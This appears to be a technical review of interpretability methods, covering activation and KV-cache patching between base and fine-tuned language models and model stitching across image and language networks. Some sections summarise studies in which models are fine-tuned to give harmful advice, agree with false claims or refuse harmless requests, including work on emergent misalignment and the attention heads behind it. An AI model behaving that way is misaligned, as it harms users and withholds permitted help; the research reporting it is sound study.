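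This account is sensible, but the method has two biases. Sun and colleagues moved only a head's query and output matrices, because some of their models share keys and values between heads, so they could have missed changes stored in the key and value matrices. They also kept only the six tasks for which they found a reliable internal direction. On those tasks, copying the top-ranked 5% of heads and neurons restored a substantial share of the instruction-following ability itself. This is better evidence than the internal score.

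Their work also gives a rough check on the small-change formula. Testing every neuron separately in the 13-billion-weight model took about 20 days of computing, so they also estimated each effect from the gradient, which took 28 seconds. The estimate and the full test agreed on 80% of the 1,000 top-ranked neurons in the smallest model but only 49% in the largest. The effects of fine-tuning are therefore only partly linear, even for changes this small.

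In an earlier experiment described in *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026), Prakash and colleagues (2024) copied the outputs of attention heads from fine-tuned models into their base model. The task was entity tracking, which requires a model to follow what happens to the things a text mentions. Prakash and colleagues found that fine-tuning can improve a circuit the base model already has. The equation above implies that swapping outputs can show where the improved signal is useful but not which weights produced it.

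### What the prompt carries

Loos and Eberle used one model to process a prompt and another to generate the answer. When a transformer generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Loos and Eberle gave a fine-tuned model's cache of the prompt to the base model, which then generated the answer with its own weights. They also gave the base model's cache to the fine-tuned model. In a third version, the model that had processed the prompt also supplied the cache for the answer's tokens.

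They taught 12 behaviours to three models with 4 to 8 billion weights, using LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weight matrices. The results depended mainly on the type of behaviour:

- **Conventions**, such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests, mostly moved with the cache. They mostly disappeared when the fine-tuned model used the base model's cache.
- **Dispositions**, such as giving harmful advice or agreeing with false claims, also moved to a large extent. For harmful medical advice, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, the base model never did, and the base model with the full cache did so 4.8% of the time.
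- **Capabilities**, such as extracting records from text or converting sentences into a formal notation, mostly did not move. Converting Georgian or Hungarian spelling into pronunciation moved only in part.

A plausible explanation is that the base model already knows German and needs only a signal to use it. The cache can carry that signal, much as an instruction in the prompt could, but it doesn't give the base model a skill it lacks. Loos and Eberle note that a cache trained to carry a skill can do so, so their result concerns what ordinary fine-tuning puts in the cache.

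The signal was concentrated at a few positions, especially the system prompt, the markers between chat turns, and the last token of the prompt. These tokens were the same in every training example, so fine-tuning could reliably attach a behaviour to them.

The division between cache and weights also depended on the training settings. With the standard settings, a Qwen2.5 model that had learned to answer in German stopped doing so when it used the base model's cache. After training with a learning rate 20 times as high, it still answered in German 86% of the time with the base model's cache. In one fully fine-tuned version, the model's cache made the base model answer in German only 21% of the time, although the fine-tuned model itself almost always did. Training can therefore change where the same behaviour is located, which is a problem for any claim that a function has one natural location.

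The operations on related models answer different questions:

| What moves | What a success locates |
|---|---|
| All weights of some layers | A range of depths that holds enough of a learned difference |
| The weights of one head or neuron | Changed weights that can recreate the signal |
| The output of one head or neuron | A point where the signal is present and later parts can use it |
| The keys and values of earlier tokens | Whether the behaviour arises while reading the prompt or writing the answer |

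### Three heads shared by misaligned models

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one field can make it give harmful answers in unrelated ones, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. They asked whether the same attention heads caused the effect in all three.

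Researchers copied the output of one head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the base model and measured how far this moved the residual stream in a direction associated with misaligned answers. Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five for every model, an overlap that chance would almost never produce. But all three models started with the same heads in the same positions, so they may have strengthened a mechanism already in the base model instead of developing the same one independently.

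The heads affect behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the base model's as it wrote its answers. The share of misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. Replacing random heads from the same layers had much less effect, and the answers did not become less coherent.

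They then moved the outputs of the three shared heads between the models. They used fixed answers and scored how strongly a model preferred a misaligned answer to an aligned one. A recovery of one means the donor's heads had the same effect as the recipient's own, relative to heads from the base model.

| Donor | Medical recipient | Finance recipient | Sports recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
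| Finance | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Sports | 1.19 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Small denominators explain much of why some values exceed one, so these values are only weak evidence that some donor heads work better than the recipient's own. Each figure is an average over only eight or nine prompts. In the medical model, the two largest recoveries, 2.73 and 2.32, came from the two prompts where its own heads had the least effect. Without those prompts, the sports donor's average falls from 1.19 to about 0.87. Dividing the average effects, instead of averaging the separate ratios, gives a value close to one for both the sports and the finance donor.

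On one of the two prompts, the recovery of 2.32 is also misleading because it reflects a shift away from the misaligned answer. The medical model's own heads slightly reduced its preference for that answer, and the finance donor's heads reduced it further.

The low value of 0.59 is probably more informative than the overshoots. The medical heads had a weaker effect in the finance model on seven of the eight prompts, so the heads are only partly interchangeable. Haseeb and Tahir used fixed answers, all produced by the medical model, and did not test whether the transfers change what a model writes freely. All the donors had learned from harmful advice. Moving the same heads from a model trained on good advice would show how much of the recovery is specific to misalignment, since any fine-tuned donor might provide some of it.

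## Stitching together separately trained networks

Separately trained networks do not share the coordinates that allow parts to be swapped directly between models fine-tuned from the same base. Researchers therefore use model stitching, which joins the first part of one network to the last part of another through a small trained map called the stitching layer.

### The stitched network and how to fit it

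Let $f$ be the donor and $g$ the recipient. Write $f_{\le i}$ for the donor's first $i$ layers and $g_{>j}$ for everything in the recipient after layer $j$. With a stitching layer $T$, the combined network computes

$$h(x) = g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\le i}(x))\big).$$

A typical experiment has six steps:

1. Freeze the weights of both networks, so that only $T$ can learn.
2. Choose the layers $i$ and $j$, often at a similar depth in both networks.
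3. Restrict $T$ to a family of simple maps.
4. Fit $T$ on training data, either by task-loss matching (making $h$ get the task right) or by direct matching (making $T$'s output resemble the recipient's own activations). This choice can change the verdict.
5. Compare $h$ with the intact recipient on new data.
6. Repeat the experiment with an untrained donor as a control.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, call the outcome of step 5 the stitching penalty:

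$$\text{penalty} = \min_T L\big(g_{>j}\circ T\circ f_{\le i}\big) - L(g),$$

where $L$ is the error on the task. A penalty of zero means that the donor's layers serve the recipient as well as its own did, and a negative penalty means that they serve it better.

The family of maps in step 3 determines which differences between two networks count as superficial. The last column of the table gives the number of adjustable values when both networks use vectors with 512 entries.

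| Family | Differences it can undo | Adjustable values |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | The same neurons in another order | None, only the order |
| Rotation | The same features along other perpendicular directions | 130,816 |
| Affine map | Rotation, stretching, skewing and a constant shift | 262,656 |
| 1×1 convolution | The same as an affine map, applied identically at every location in an image | 262,656 |

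In a transformer, the stitching layer is usually an affine map applied separately at each token position. Like a 1×1 convolution, it can't move information between positions, so only the two networks can do that.

Bansal and colleagues see a simple stitching layer as a compromise between using no map and retraining all the layers after the join. With no map, even two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons would look incompatible. They found that retraining all the later layers can fail to distinguish a trained donor from a random one.

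### An example with two rotated features

Suppose the donor's state after layer $i$ has just two entries. The first, $a_1$, is $+1$ for a plural noun and $-1$ for a singular one. The second, $a_2$, is $+1$ if the text is French and $-1$ if it is English. The recipient represents the same two facts, rotated by 90 degrees:

$$b = Ra, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad\text{so } b = (-a_2,\ a_1).$$

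The recipient's later layers therefore read the number of the noun from the second entry and the language from the first entry with its sign reversed. If an experimenter passes $a$ to these layers without a map, they read $a_2$ as the number and $-a_1$ as the language. For a plural noun in an English text, $a = (1, -1)$, so they read the language correctly but read the noun as singular. In each of the four cases, exactly one of the two readings is correct. If the cases are equally common, each reading is right half the time, which is no better than guessing, even though the donor's state contains both facts.

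Setting $T = R$ restores the function exactly. Two examples are enough to find $R$, so the experimenter doesn't need to know it in advance. A plural noun in French gives the pair $(1,1) \to (-1,1)$, and a plural noun in English gives $(1,-1) \to (1,1)$. Half the sum of these pairs is $(1,0) \to (0,1)$ and half their difference is $(0,1) \to (-1,0)$, which give the two columns of $R$. A permutation would not have been enough, because swapping the entries repairs the number but leaves the language reversed in every case.

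Now suppose that the task is to say whether the two features have the same sign, so the answer is the product $a_1a_2$. The recipient's early layers compute this product and its later layers only report it, while the donor's layers have not computed it. No affine map can make up for this. Over the four cases, the product is uncorrelated with both $a_1$ and $a_2$, so the best affine prediction is always zero. But a map with only two neurons can do it:

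$$\max(0,\ a_1+a_2) + \max(0,\ -a_1-a_2) - 1 = a_1a_2.$$

The stitched network would now be right every time, even though $T$ solved the task. A large enough $T$ could solve it from the raw input, without the donor. Even an affine $T$ can solve part of the task if a linear classifier could complete it from the donor's state.

### Stitching image networks

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced stitching layers in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* to find out whether separately trained image networks really differ or only appear to. They called the stitched networks "Franken-CNNs". According to Bansal and colleagues, Lenc and Vedaldi found that some early layers of a network trained on photographs of places were compatible with AlexNet, which was trained to recognize objects.

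In a longer paper with the same title, Lenc and Vedaldi (2018) compared layers across three quite different designs, AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The networks also differ in accuracy. AlexNet's top five guesses missed the right label for 19.6% of images, compared with 7.7% for ResNet-50. They found that compatibility depended on the layers' spatial resolution and on the networks' complexity and depth.

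Bansal and colleagues used stitching more systematically, training pairs of networks with the same architecture from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and stitching each pair at many depths. The architectures included residual networks of 18 and 164 layers, a plain five-layer network and a vision transformer. The stitched networks had error rates at most about 3 percentage points higher than the originals. On the larger ImageNet dataset, they stitched networks trained without labels into one trained with labels, and the error rate rose by at most about 5 points.

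Better donors could also improve a recipient. Early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images raised the accuracy of one trained on 10,000. Layers from a wide network improved a narrow one, but the narrow network's layers did not help the wide one.

Stitching the untrained donor's later layers into a trained network caused a large penalty, so the stitching layer wasn't simply learning the task. But the penalty was small for the first few layers, because even random layers there pass on most of the information the recipient needs. A successful stitch near the input is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing.

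### Why not just measure similarity?

Recording two networks' activations on the same inputs and calculating a similarity score takes less compute than stitching. A common score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much inputs with similar activations in one network also have similar activations in the other. Bansal and colleagues found that CKA and stitching can give very different results. For networks trained with and without labels on CIFAR-10, CKA varied between 0.35 and 0.9 depending on the layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. For networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images, CKA fell to about zero at some layers, yet the better network's layers still worked in the weaker one.

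They give several reasons to prefer stitching to CKA. Adding 1,000 random entries to a network's activations would lower CKA, but a stitching layer could ignore them. CKA is also symmetric, so it can't show that one network's layers are better than another's. And a stitching penalty of 3 points has a plain meaning, unlike the difference between a CKA of 0.8 and 0.9. However, each stitching comparison requires training a map and depends on the chosen task.

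Similarity scores can also be a poor guide to where to join two networks. In *KLAS* (Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), ranking the possible joins between two vision transformers by CKA recovered only 5.5% of a set of joins that had given good results. A score based on the predictions of small classifiers attached to each layer recovered 88.9%. However, Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned the networks after joining them, so their results show which joins are good starting points for fine-tuning but don't establish which frozen halves fit together.

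### When similarity guarantees a good stitch

There is still a mathematical connection between the two approaches. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, proved that enough similarity guarantees a successful stitch. Their starting point is kernel alignment, of which CKA is a variant. For each network, take the inner product of the activations for every pair of inputs and collect the results in a matrix, $K_1$ for the donor and $K_2$ for the recipient. The alignment is

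$$A(K_1, K_2) = \frac{\langle K_1, K_2\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle K_1, K_1\rangle\,\langle K_2, K_2\rangle}},$$

where $\langle K_1, K_2\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Rotation leaves every inner product unchanged, so the two networks in the example above have an alignment of exactly one.

The bound itself uses a related measure of misalignment, the average squared error that remains when the best linear map predicts the recipient's activations from the donor's:

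$$D = \min_S\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\|S f_{\le i}(x) - g_{\le j}(x)\big\|^2 .$$

If $R_g$ is the recipient's own error and $R_{\text{stitch}}$ is the error of the best stitched network, the theorem is equivalent to

$$\sqrt{R_{\text{stitch}}} \;\le\; \sqrt{R_g} + \kappa\sqrt{D}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the largest factor by which the recipient's remaining layers can magnify a change in their input. In the proof, the translated state differs from the recipient's own state by a root-mean-square distance of $\sqrt{D}$. The later layers magnify this difference by at most $\kappa$, and the result adds to the error the recipient already made.

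The theorem assumes a linear stitching layer, squared-error loss, and a finite $\kappa$. It concerns the best possible map over the whole input distribution, so it doesn't account for errors from fitting $T$ to a limited sample.

In deep networks, the guarantee may be too loose to be useful. With $R_g = 0.04$ and $D = 0.01$, the stitched error is at most 0.09 if $\kappa = 1$, but if $\kappa = 10$, the limit is 1.44, or 36 times the original error. Garcia estimated a factor of about 12 for a single layer's update in the last layers of Pythia-410M. The actual damage could be far below the limit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

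Insulla and colleagues also point out that networks can stitch well without being similar. One example is a donor that contains the 1,000 random entries.

They also show that if only a linear layer remains of the recipient, the best stitched network has the same error as the donor with its own best linear output layer. Suppose the recipient's last layer multiplies by a matrix $W$. The stitched network then multiplies the donor's state by $WT$, and as long as $W$ can produce every possible output, a suitable $T$ can make $WT$ equal any matrix. The lowest achievable error therefore doesn't depend on the recipient, so the stitch tests only the donor.

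### Language models of the same family

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, joined pairs of smaller and larger language models from the same family, with the same tokenizer and training data. They picked a layer of the small model and joined it to the layer of the large model whose activations correlated with it best. They used direct matching to fit an affine map in each direction, with a penalty that pushed the two maps to undo each other.

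They report the prediction loss on web text. The table converts it to perplexity, where lower is better.

| Pair | Small model | Large model | Small model's early layers, large model's late layers | Large model's early layers, small model's late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 and 160 million weights | 37 | 23 | 54 | 67 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 22 | 16 | 22 | 29 |
| Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion weights | 12 | 11 | 27 | 15 |

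Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models as close to the originals. This is fair for GPT-2 small joined to GPT-2 medium, which predicts text about as well as GPT-2 small alone, but it overstates the result for the Gemma pair. Joining the small Gemma model's early layers to the large one's late layers produced a hybrid with more than twice the perplexity of either original. No hybrid did better than the smaller model alone, whereas in the image experiments better early layers improved a weaker network.

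The loss doesn't seem to come mainly from information that the mapping discards. When the group mapped Gemma 2B's state into the 9B model's coordinates and back, the small model's loss rose by less than 1%. The map evidently preserved what the small model needed, but in a form that the large model's later layers could use less well.

The same maps can translate individual directions. Chen and colleagues moved three kinds of tool between models:

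- **Sparse autoencoders**, which break activations down into many features. One transferred from a small model was worse than one trained on the large model, but as a starting point for training it saved 30–50% of the computation at high accuracy.
- **Probes**, which are simple classifiers that read a property from activations. Probes trained on Pythia-70M worked about as well on Pythia-160M's translated activations as probes trained on the larger model itself, averaged over eight datasets.
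- **Steering vectors**, which an experimenter adds to the stream to change a model's behaviour. Vectors that made one Gemma model answer in another language often did the same in the other. They worked well for some languages and barely at all for others, with better results for more common languages.

Some features transferred better than others between the two GPT-2 models. Structural features, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, fairly consistently had similar effects in both models. Semantic features, such as one that responds to food, tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that a larger model uses much of its extra capacity for specialized meanings, which a smaller model's features could not represent.

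### Joining models only at the output

In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) stitched together models from different developers, but only after the donor's last layer. They converted the donor's final hidden state with an affine map, fitted to 4,000 examples, and used the recipient's output matrix to pick the next token. The table shows the percentage of 100 MMLU questions each combination answered correctly. Guessing would give 25%.

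| Donor of all layers | Recipient's output matrix | Donor alone | Recipient alone | Stitched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | 70 | 58 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-270M | 70 | 22 | 68 |
| Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | 58 | 42 | 58 |
| Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 58 | 70 | 48 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | 42 | 70 | 28 |

Test scores depend mostly on the donor. Qwen kept almost all of its accuracy even with the output matrix of a model that can't do the test at all, as one would expect if the donor has already computed the answer. This is close to the case in which Insulla and colleagues showed that the recipient makes no difference. But these output matrices score far more tokens than the hidden state has entries, so the recipient's matrix still rules out some sets of token scores, whatever map $T$ is used.

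Writing freely was harder for the stitched models. Two language models acting as judges gave the 11 best pairs 3.9 to 4.7 points out of 10, compared with 6.5 to 7.1 for large models on their own. Pairs whose tokenizers split text in the same way did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across 23 pairs. This makes sense because the hidden state at the output mainly encodes the next token. If the donor is about to produce "un" and the recipient's vocabulary has "unhappy" as one token, no simple map between their predictions will always be right. But tokenizers can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral-Nemo's layers with Qwen2.5-14B's output matrix scored 4.1, while the reverse combination scored 1.9 with the same two tokenizers.

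Gorbett and Jana then tried joining Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B at earlier layers. Joins a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through gave 0% accuracy in both directions, and only joins at the last one or two layers worked. They conclude that the compatibility lies in the models' output space and is not evidence of shared reasoning.

The conclusion about the final layers is sound, but the zeros are weak evidence that the middle layers are incompatible. The paper describes sending the translated states through the recipient's output matrix, but does not say that the recipient's remaining layers ran first. If they didn't, failure was likely even if the middle layers were compatible, because later layers normally process a middle layer's state before it reaches the output matrix. Sending the recipient's own middle-layer states along the same path would show whether the path itself causes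 the failure.

The paper also says that these maps fit their training data to machine precision. This probably means that the fitting procedure found the best available map, which could still predict the activations poorly. It can't mean that the predictions were perfect, since a linear map with a few thousand inputs couldn't normally achieve that for 1.55 million token pairs.

### Joining a recurrent model to a transformer

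Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *NinaXander*, took two models with different architectures and joined them at the middle. They used a Pythia transformer with 6.9 billion weights and RWKV-4-Raven, a recurrent model with 7.4 billion weights, which carries a fixed-size memory from token to token instead of attending to all earlier tokens. The group deliberately chose a favourable pair, as both models have 32 layers, 4,096 entries in the stream and the same tokenizer, and were trained on the same base collection of text.

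The stitching layer was a small nonlinear network with 268 million weights that converted each model's states into a shared space and back. Kotama and colleagues used the same network for every layer and in both directions. They trained it to reconstruct each model's states and to bring the two models' representations of the same token closer together, not to answer questions. The table shows accuracy on two sets of science questions, where guessing gives about 25%.

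| First part | Second part | ARC-Easy | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia alone | | 65.3 | 81.0 |
| RWKV alone | | 61.8 | 67.0 |
| Pythia, 5 layers | RWKV, 27 layers | 62.2 | 69.2 |
| Pythia, 17 layers | RWKV, 15 layers | 57.5 | 68.0 |
| RWKV, 5 layers | Pythia, 27 layers | 59.6 | 70.9 |
| RWKV, 17 layers | Pythia, 15 layers | 48.6 | 54.5 |

The hybrids work, but none matched Pythia. Only one beat RWKV by a statistically significant margin, on SciQ, and that advantage disappeared when the group scored the answers differently.

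As a control, Kotama and colleagues sent Pythia's state after five layers through the stitching layer and back into Pythia itself. SciQ accuracy fell from 81.0% to 74.8%, so the conversion alone accounted for about 6 of the 10 points that Pythia lost when RWKV supplied its first five layers. In a second control, they skipped the second model and sent Pythia's state after five layers directly to Pythia's own output. Accuracy was only 30.5%, compared with 69.2% when the state went through RWKV's later layers, so most of the accuracy depended on those layers. They did not test an untrained donor. That control would matter most for these early joins, because random early layers worked fairly well in image networks.

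An affine map was nearly as good as the nonlinear one when Pythia came first, but 8 to 23 points worse when RWKV came first. The two kinds of map had different training data and objectives, so the gap doesn't prove that RWKV's states need a nonlinear map.

The hybrids did much worse on ordinary text. One with five Pythia layers followed by RWKV had a perplexity of 45 on Wikipedia articles, compared with 11 for RWKV and 16 for Pythia. Its stitching layer had been trained only on short instructions and answers. An affine map fitted to Wikipedia text lowered the perplexity to 22. Much of the damage therefore came from the original stitching layer, not from a basic mismatch between the models.

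### Why the results differ

These studies seem to disagree about whether the middle layers of different language models are compatible. Chen and colleagues and Kotama and colleagues made working joins there, but Gorbett and Jana did not. The most likely reason is that the first two groups ran the rest of the recipient model and Gorbett and Jana may not have. Their models also had different tokenizers and training data, so the middle layers may really have been less compatible.

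The result also depends on the metric. NinaXander looks close to its weaker parent in multiple-choice accuracy, which can hide a lot of damage, but its perplexity is about four times worse.

Better early layers helped image networks but not language models, possibly because the researchers fitted the map differently. Bansal and colleagues trained $T$ on the task itself, so it could concentrate on the directions that the recipient uses. Kotama and colleagues used direct matching, which gives equally large errors the same weight whether or not the direction matters to the recipient. The effect was visible when RWKV came first. The stitching layer explained about 57% of the variance in Pythia's states both after 5 layers and after 17, but SciQ accuracy dropped from 70.9% to 54.5%.

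### An interface between two halves

A successful stitch shows that the donor's state at the join contains what the recipient's later layers need, in a form that a simple map can convert. In this sense the two networks share an interface, and the donor's front half is portable because it keeps its function in front of a different back half. If the untrained donor fails at the same join, the shared interface is a product of training. Bansal and colleagues describe the ability to plug in better layers without retraining the rest as a certain kind of modularity.

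Stitching provides little evidence about modules inside either half. The recipient receives only the donor's output at the join, so replacing the donor's half with a lookup table that returned the same activations wouldn't change the stitched network's behavior. The test therefore can't distinguish a half made of separate parts from one in which every neuron contributes to everything, if both produce the same output. Stitching also doesn't reveal natural boundaries between layers, at least in the image networks, where joins worked at every depth that Bansal and colleagues tried.

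The two networks don't have to be joined at the same layer, which is another reason not to treat a matched pair of layers as the same module. In NinaXander's two parents, a linear map could predict almost any layer's state from almost any layer of the other model. The layer with the same number was the best match for only 3 of the 32 layers, so the correspondence between equal depths was mostly the experimenters' choice.

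To test for modules inside the halves, an experimenter has to move less than the whole state. In the two-feature example, the experimenter could take the noun's number from the donor and keep the language from the recipient. If the features are separate modules in both networks, the recipient's answers about number should follow the donor's input while its answers about language stay the same. The steering vectors of Chen and colleagues come closest to this test, because each one adds a single direction to a running model.

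## Stitches that work for the wrong reason

Training a stitching layer on the task rewards only right answers, so the stitched network can count as a success even if the recipient's later layers receive input unlike anything they normally get. In the example with two rotated features, the recipient's state is always one of the four points $(\pm1, \pm1)$, and its second entry gives the noun's number. If the task tests only number, the stitching layer could send every plural noun to $(0, 50)$. The intact recipient never produces that state, but its later layers would still output "plural".

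Image classifiers leave even more room for this. With ten classes, the map only has to send all images of each class to one state that triggers the right label. A perfect score would then show that the donor separates the ten classes, but not that the two networks represent images alike.

### Layers that fit too many others

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) ran into the problem in *Model Stitching* when they extended the work of Bansal and colleagues, who had stitched only layers at equal depth. They trained 16 small ResNets of 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10 and stitched every ordered pair at every combination of blocks. Each donor layer fitted almost every recipient layer at the same relative depth or earlier, often with accuracy near 90%, although they had expected it to fit only one or two at a similar depth. Stitching an early donor layer to a late recipient layer worked much less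 well.

One explanation is that a late donor layer has already computed the class, so the map only needs to pass it on. An early layer hasn't, and a simple map can't replace the missing layers. Hernandez and colleagues also suspected that the map was "hacking" the recipient with unrealistic input, so they compared the states produced by task-trained maps with those from maps trained by direct matching. The states from task-trained maps were usually further from the recipient's own, but the gap was smaller and less consistent than the researchers had predicted, so they left the question open.

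Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found stronger evidence in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10 and applied two sanity checks. Within one network, the layer most similar to a given layer should be that layer itself. Between two networks with the same architecture, it should be the layer at the same position. The table shows how often each method picked the expected layer. The row for guessing is based on the number of layers, which is 8 for the ResNets and 12 for the transformers.

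| Method | Itself, ResNet-18 | Itself, ViT-Ti | Same position, ResNet-18 | Same position, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8% | 12.5% | 8% |

Task-loss matching rated a different layer as more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself in 29 of 80 cases for ResNet-18 and 91 of 120 for the transformer. Some of these may be near-ties, because many stitches scored close to the intact network. But a similarity measure is not much use if distant layers tie with the layer itself. The transformer comparison is weaker evidence against task-loss matching in particular, since every method did badly there.

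To check whether the recipient was receiving normal activations, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to recognize unusual ones. They scored the detectors by AUROC, which is 0.5 if a detector can't tell stitched states from normal ones and 1 if it separates them completely. For task-loss matching, most values were close to 1, even where the stitched network was highly accurate. For direct matching, accuracy was high only where the states looked normal, and low where they were unusual.

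They started every task-loss map from the direct-matching solution, so training moved the maps away from normal states. This happened even for some layers stitched to themselves, where the starting map changed nothing and already gave the intact network's accuracy. A detector may also react to differences that the recipient ignores, so an AUROC near 1 shows that the input is unusual but not that the recipient is computing something different.

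### Networks that use different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together networks that they had trained to use different information. Their images showed handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. One network learned to name the digit while the colour varied at random, and another learned to name the colour while the digit varied. They fed the output of the colour network's early layers into the digit network's later layers through a map, which they trained on images in which each digit always had its own colour.

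The digit network alone scored 97.8% on these images. With the colour network's earliest layers in front, it scored 99.9%, and stitches at later layers also scored above 97.8%. The two networks are therefore compatible by the usual criterion, although the colour network had learned to ignore shape and the digit network had learned to ignore colour.

The colour network might still pass on the digit's shape, so the group removed the digits from its inputs. They used a donor trained on plain patches of colour and a recipient trained on greyscale digits, and trained and tested the map on the patches, with one colour standing for each digit. Accuracy was 100% at every join. Replacing the donor with ten random vectors, one per class, plus some noise, also worked. A version with 1,000 random clusters scored 97–100% in the later blocks of an ImageNet classifier, which itself scores 76% on real photographs.

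Smith and colleagues think these stitches work because the donor's states form well-separated clusters, whatever the clusters stand for. When they widened the random clusters in one test, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0%. Another experiment supports their account. They stitched a network to itself and trained the map to give each digit the next digit's label, so that a 7 counted as an 8. At later layers this worked about as well as the normal network, even though the network must represent a 7 and an 8 differently to tell them apart.

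Their birdsong experiment is weaker evidence. They joined the early layers of an ImageNet network to a network that recognizes birds by their songs, and the task was to sort photographs into ten classes. The stitch beat the birdsong network's own accuracy of 78% only when the join was just before the final linear layer, where it reached 88%. Insulla and colleagues showed that the recipient contributes almost nothing when only its linear layer is left.

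The untrained-donor control would have caught some of these cases. In the test with plain patches, an untrained donor also scored 100% at every join, because colours remain easy to separate after passing through random layers. Untrained donors also beat the digit network on the coloured digits, though by less than the trained ones did. Smith and colleagues take this as further support for the clustering explanation. An experimenter who had run the control would have had no grounds for saying that training had given the colour and digit networks a shared representation.

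The results also cast doubt on stitching as a way to rank donors. The patch network's early layers raised the digit network from 97.8% to 99.9%, and the digit network's early layers raised the patch network from 68.6% to 98.5%, so each donor looks better than the layers it replaced. Part of the gain comes from the map adapting to images that the recipient wasn't trained on. Stitching the digit network to itself raised its score to 99.5%.

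### What each objective asks of the map

Researchers have tried to prevent such stitches by asking more of the map than the right label. Let $y$ be the correct label, $g(x)$ the intact recipient's output probabilities and $h(x)$ those of the stitched network. Let $s_l(x)$ be the stitched network's state after the recipient's layer $l$, so that $s_j(x) = T(f_{\le i}(x))$ at the join. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, compare four objectives:

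$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{hard labels:}\quad & \min_T\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(h(x),\,y\big)\\
\text{soft labels:}\quad & \min_T\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(h(x),\,g(x)\big)\\
\text{direct matching:}\quad & \min_T\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert s_j(x)-g_{\le j}(x)\rVert\\
\text{functional latent alignment:}\quad & \min_T\ \mathbb{E}\sum_{l=j}^{k-1} c_l\,\frac{\lVert s_l(x)-g_{\le l}(x)\rVert}{\lVert g_{\le l}(x)\rVert}
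\end{aligned}
$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when the stitched network gives high probability to the target. Hard labels are the usual form of task-loss matching. Soft labels train the stitched network to reproduce the recipient's full set of probabilities, including its mistakes. Functional latent alignment, which the group proposed, compares the two networks at every layer from the join to the last one before the output. The weights $c_l$ sum to one, and $k$ is the recipient's number of layers.

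Direct matching can be too strict because it counts differences that don't affect the recipient's output. Suppose the recipient's state has two entries, one with variance 1 that later layers use and one with variance 9 that they don't. If the donor contains the first and no information about the second, the best map reproduces the first exactly and sets the second to its average. The map explains only 10% of the variance, so the networks look very different by a distance-based score, but the stitched network gives the same output as the original recipient.

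Scoring the accuracy of the stitched network solves that problem. An unrestricted affine map fitted by least squares fits each entry separately, so it doesn't sacrifice one for another, but a restricted map may have to. If the donor contained both entries but the map could carry only one direction, direct matching would carry the entry with variance 9 and leave the recipient at chance accuracy.

Small errors at the join can also lead to much larger errors in the final features. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, joined two large image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, which had learned from different data with different objectives. Fitting the map to the recipient's states at the join brought the two sets of states to within about 0.001 of each other on average, but the final features still differed much more, especially after early joins.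 Fitting the map to the recipient's final features instead kept the error at the join about as low and made the final error much smaller. With DINOv2 as the donor and a join at layer 2, this change raised accuracy on a satellite-image task from 49.4% to 51.4%.

Task-loss matching from a random start reached only 25.1% accuracy at the same join. Starting from the direct-matching map gave 33.1%, and starting from the map fitted to the final features gave 51.7%. Balogh and Jelasity still accept a failed task-loss stitch as evidence that two networks are dissimilar. These results weaken that conclusion, because the layers were compatible enough for a better-trained map to double the accuracy. Mai and colleagues used a small nonlinear network as their map, which may be harder to train than an affine one.

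### Inputs that only the donor confuses

None of the four objectives solves the problem that Smith and colleagues found. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained a donor on CIFAR-10 images with coloured pixels that revealed the class, and it did only slightly better than chance on ordinary images. Yet at deep joins, all four objectives produced high agreement between the stitched network and a recipient trained on ordinary images. If the pixels and the object always indicate the same class, matching the recipient's internal states can't show which one the donor used.

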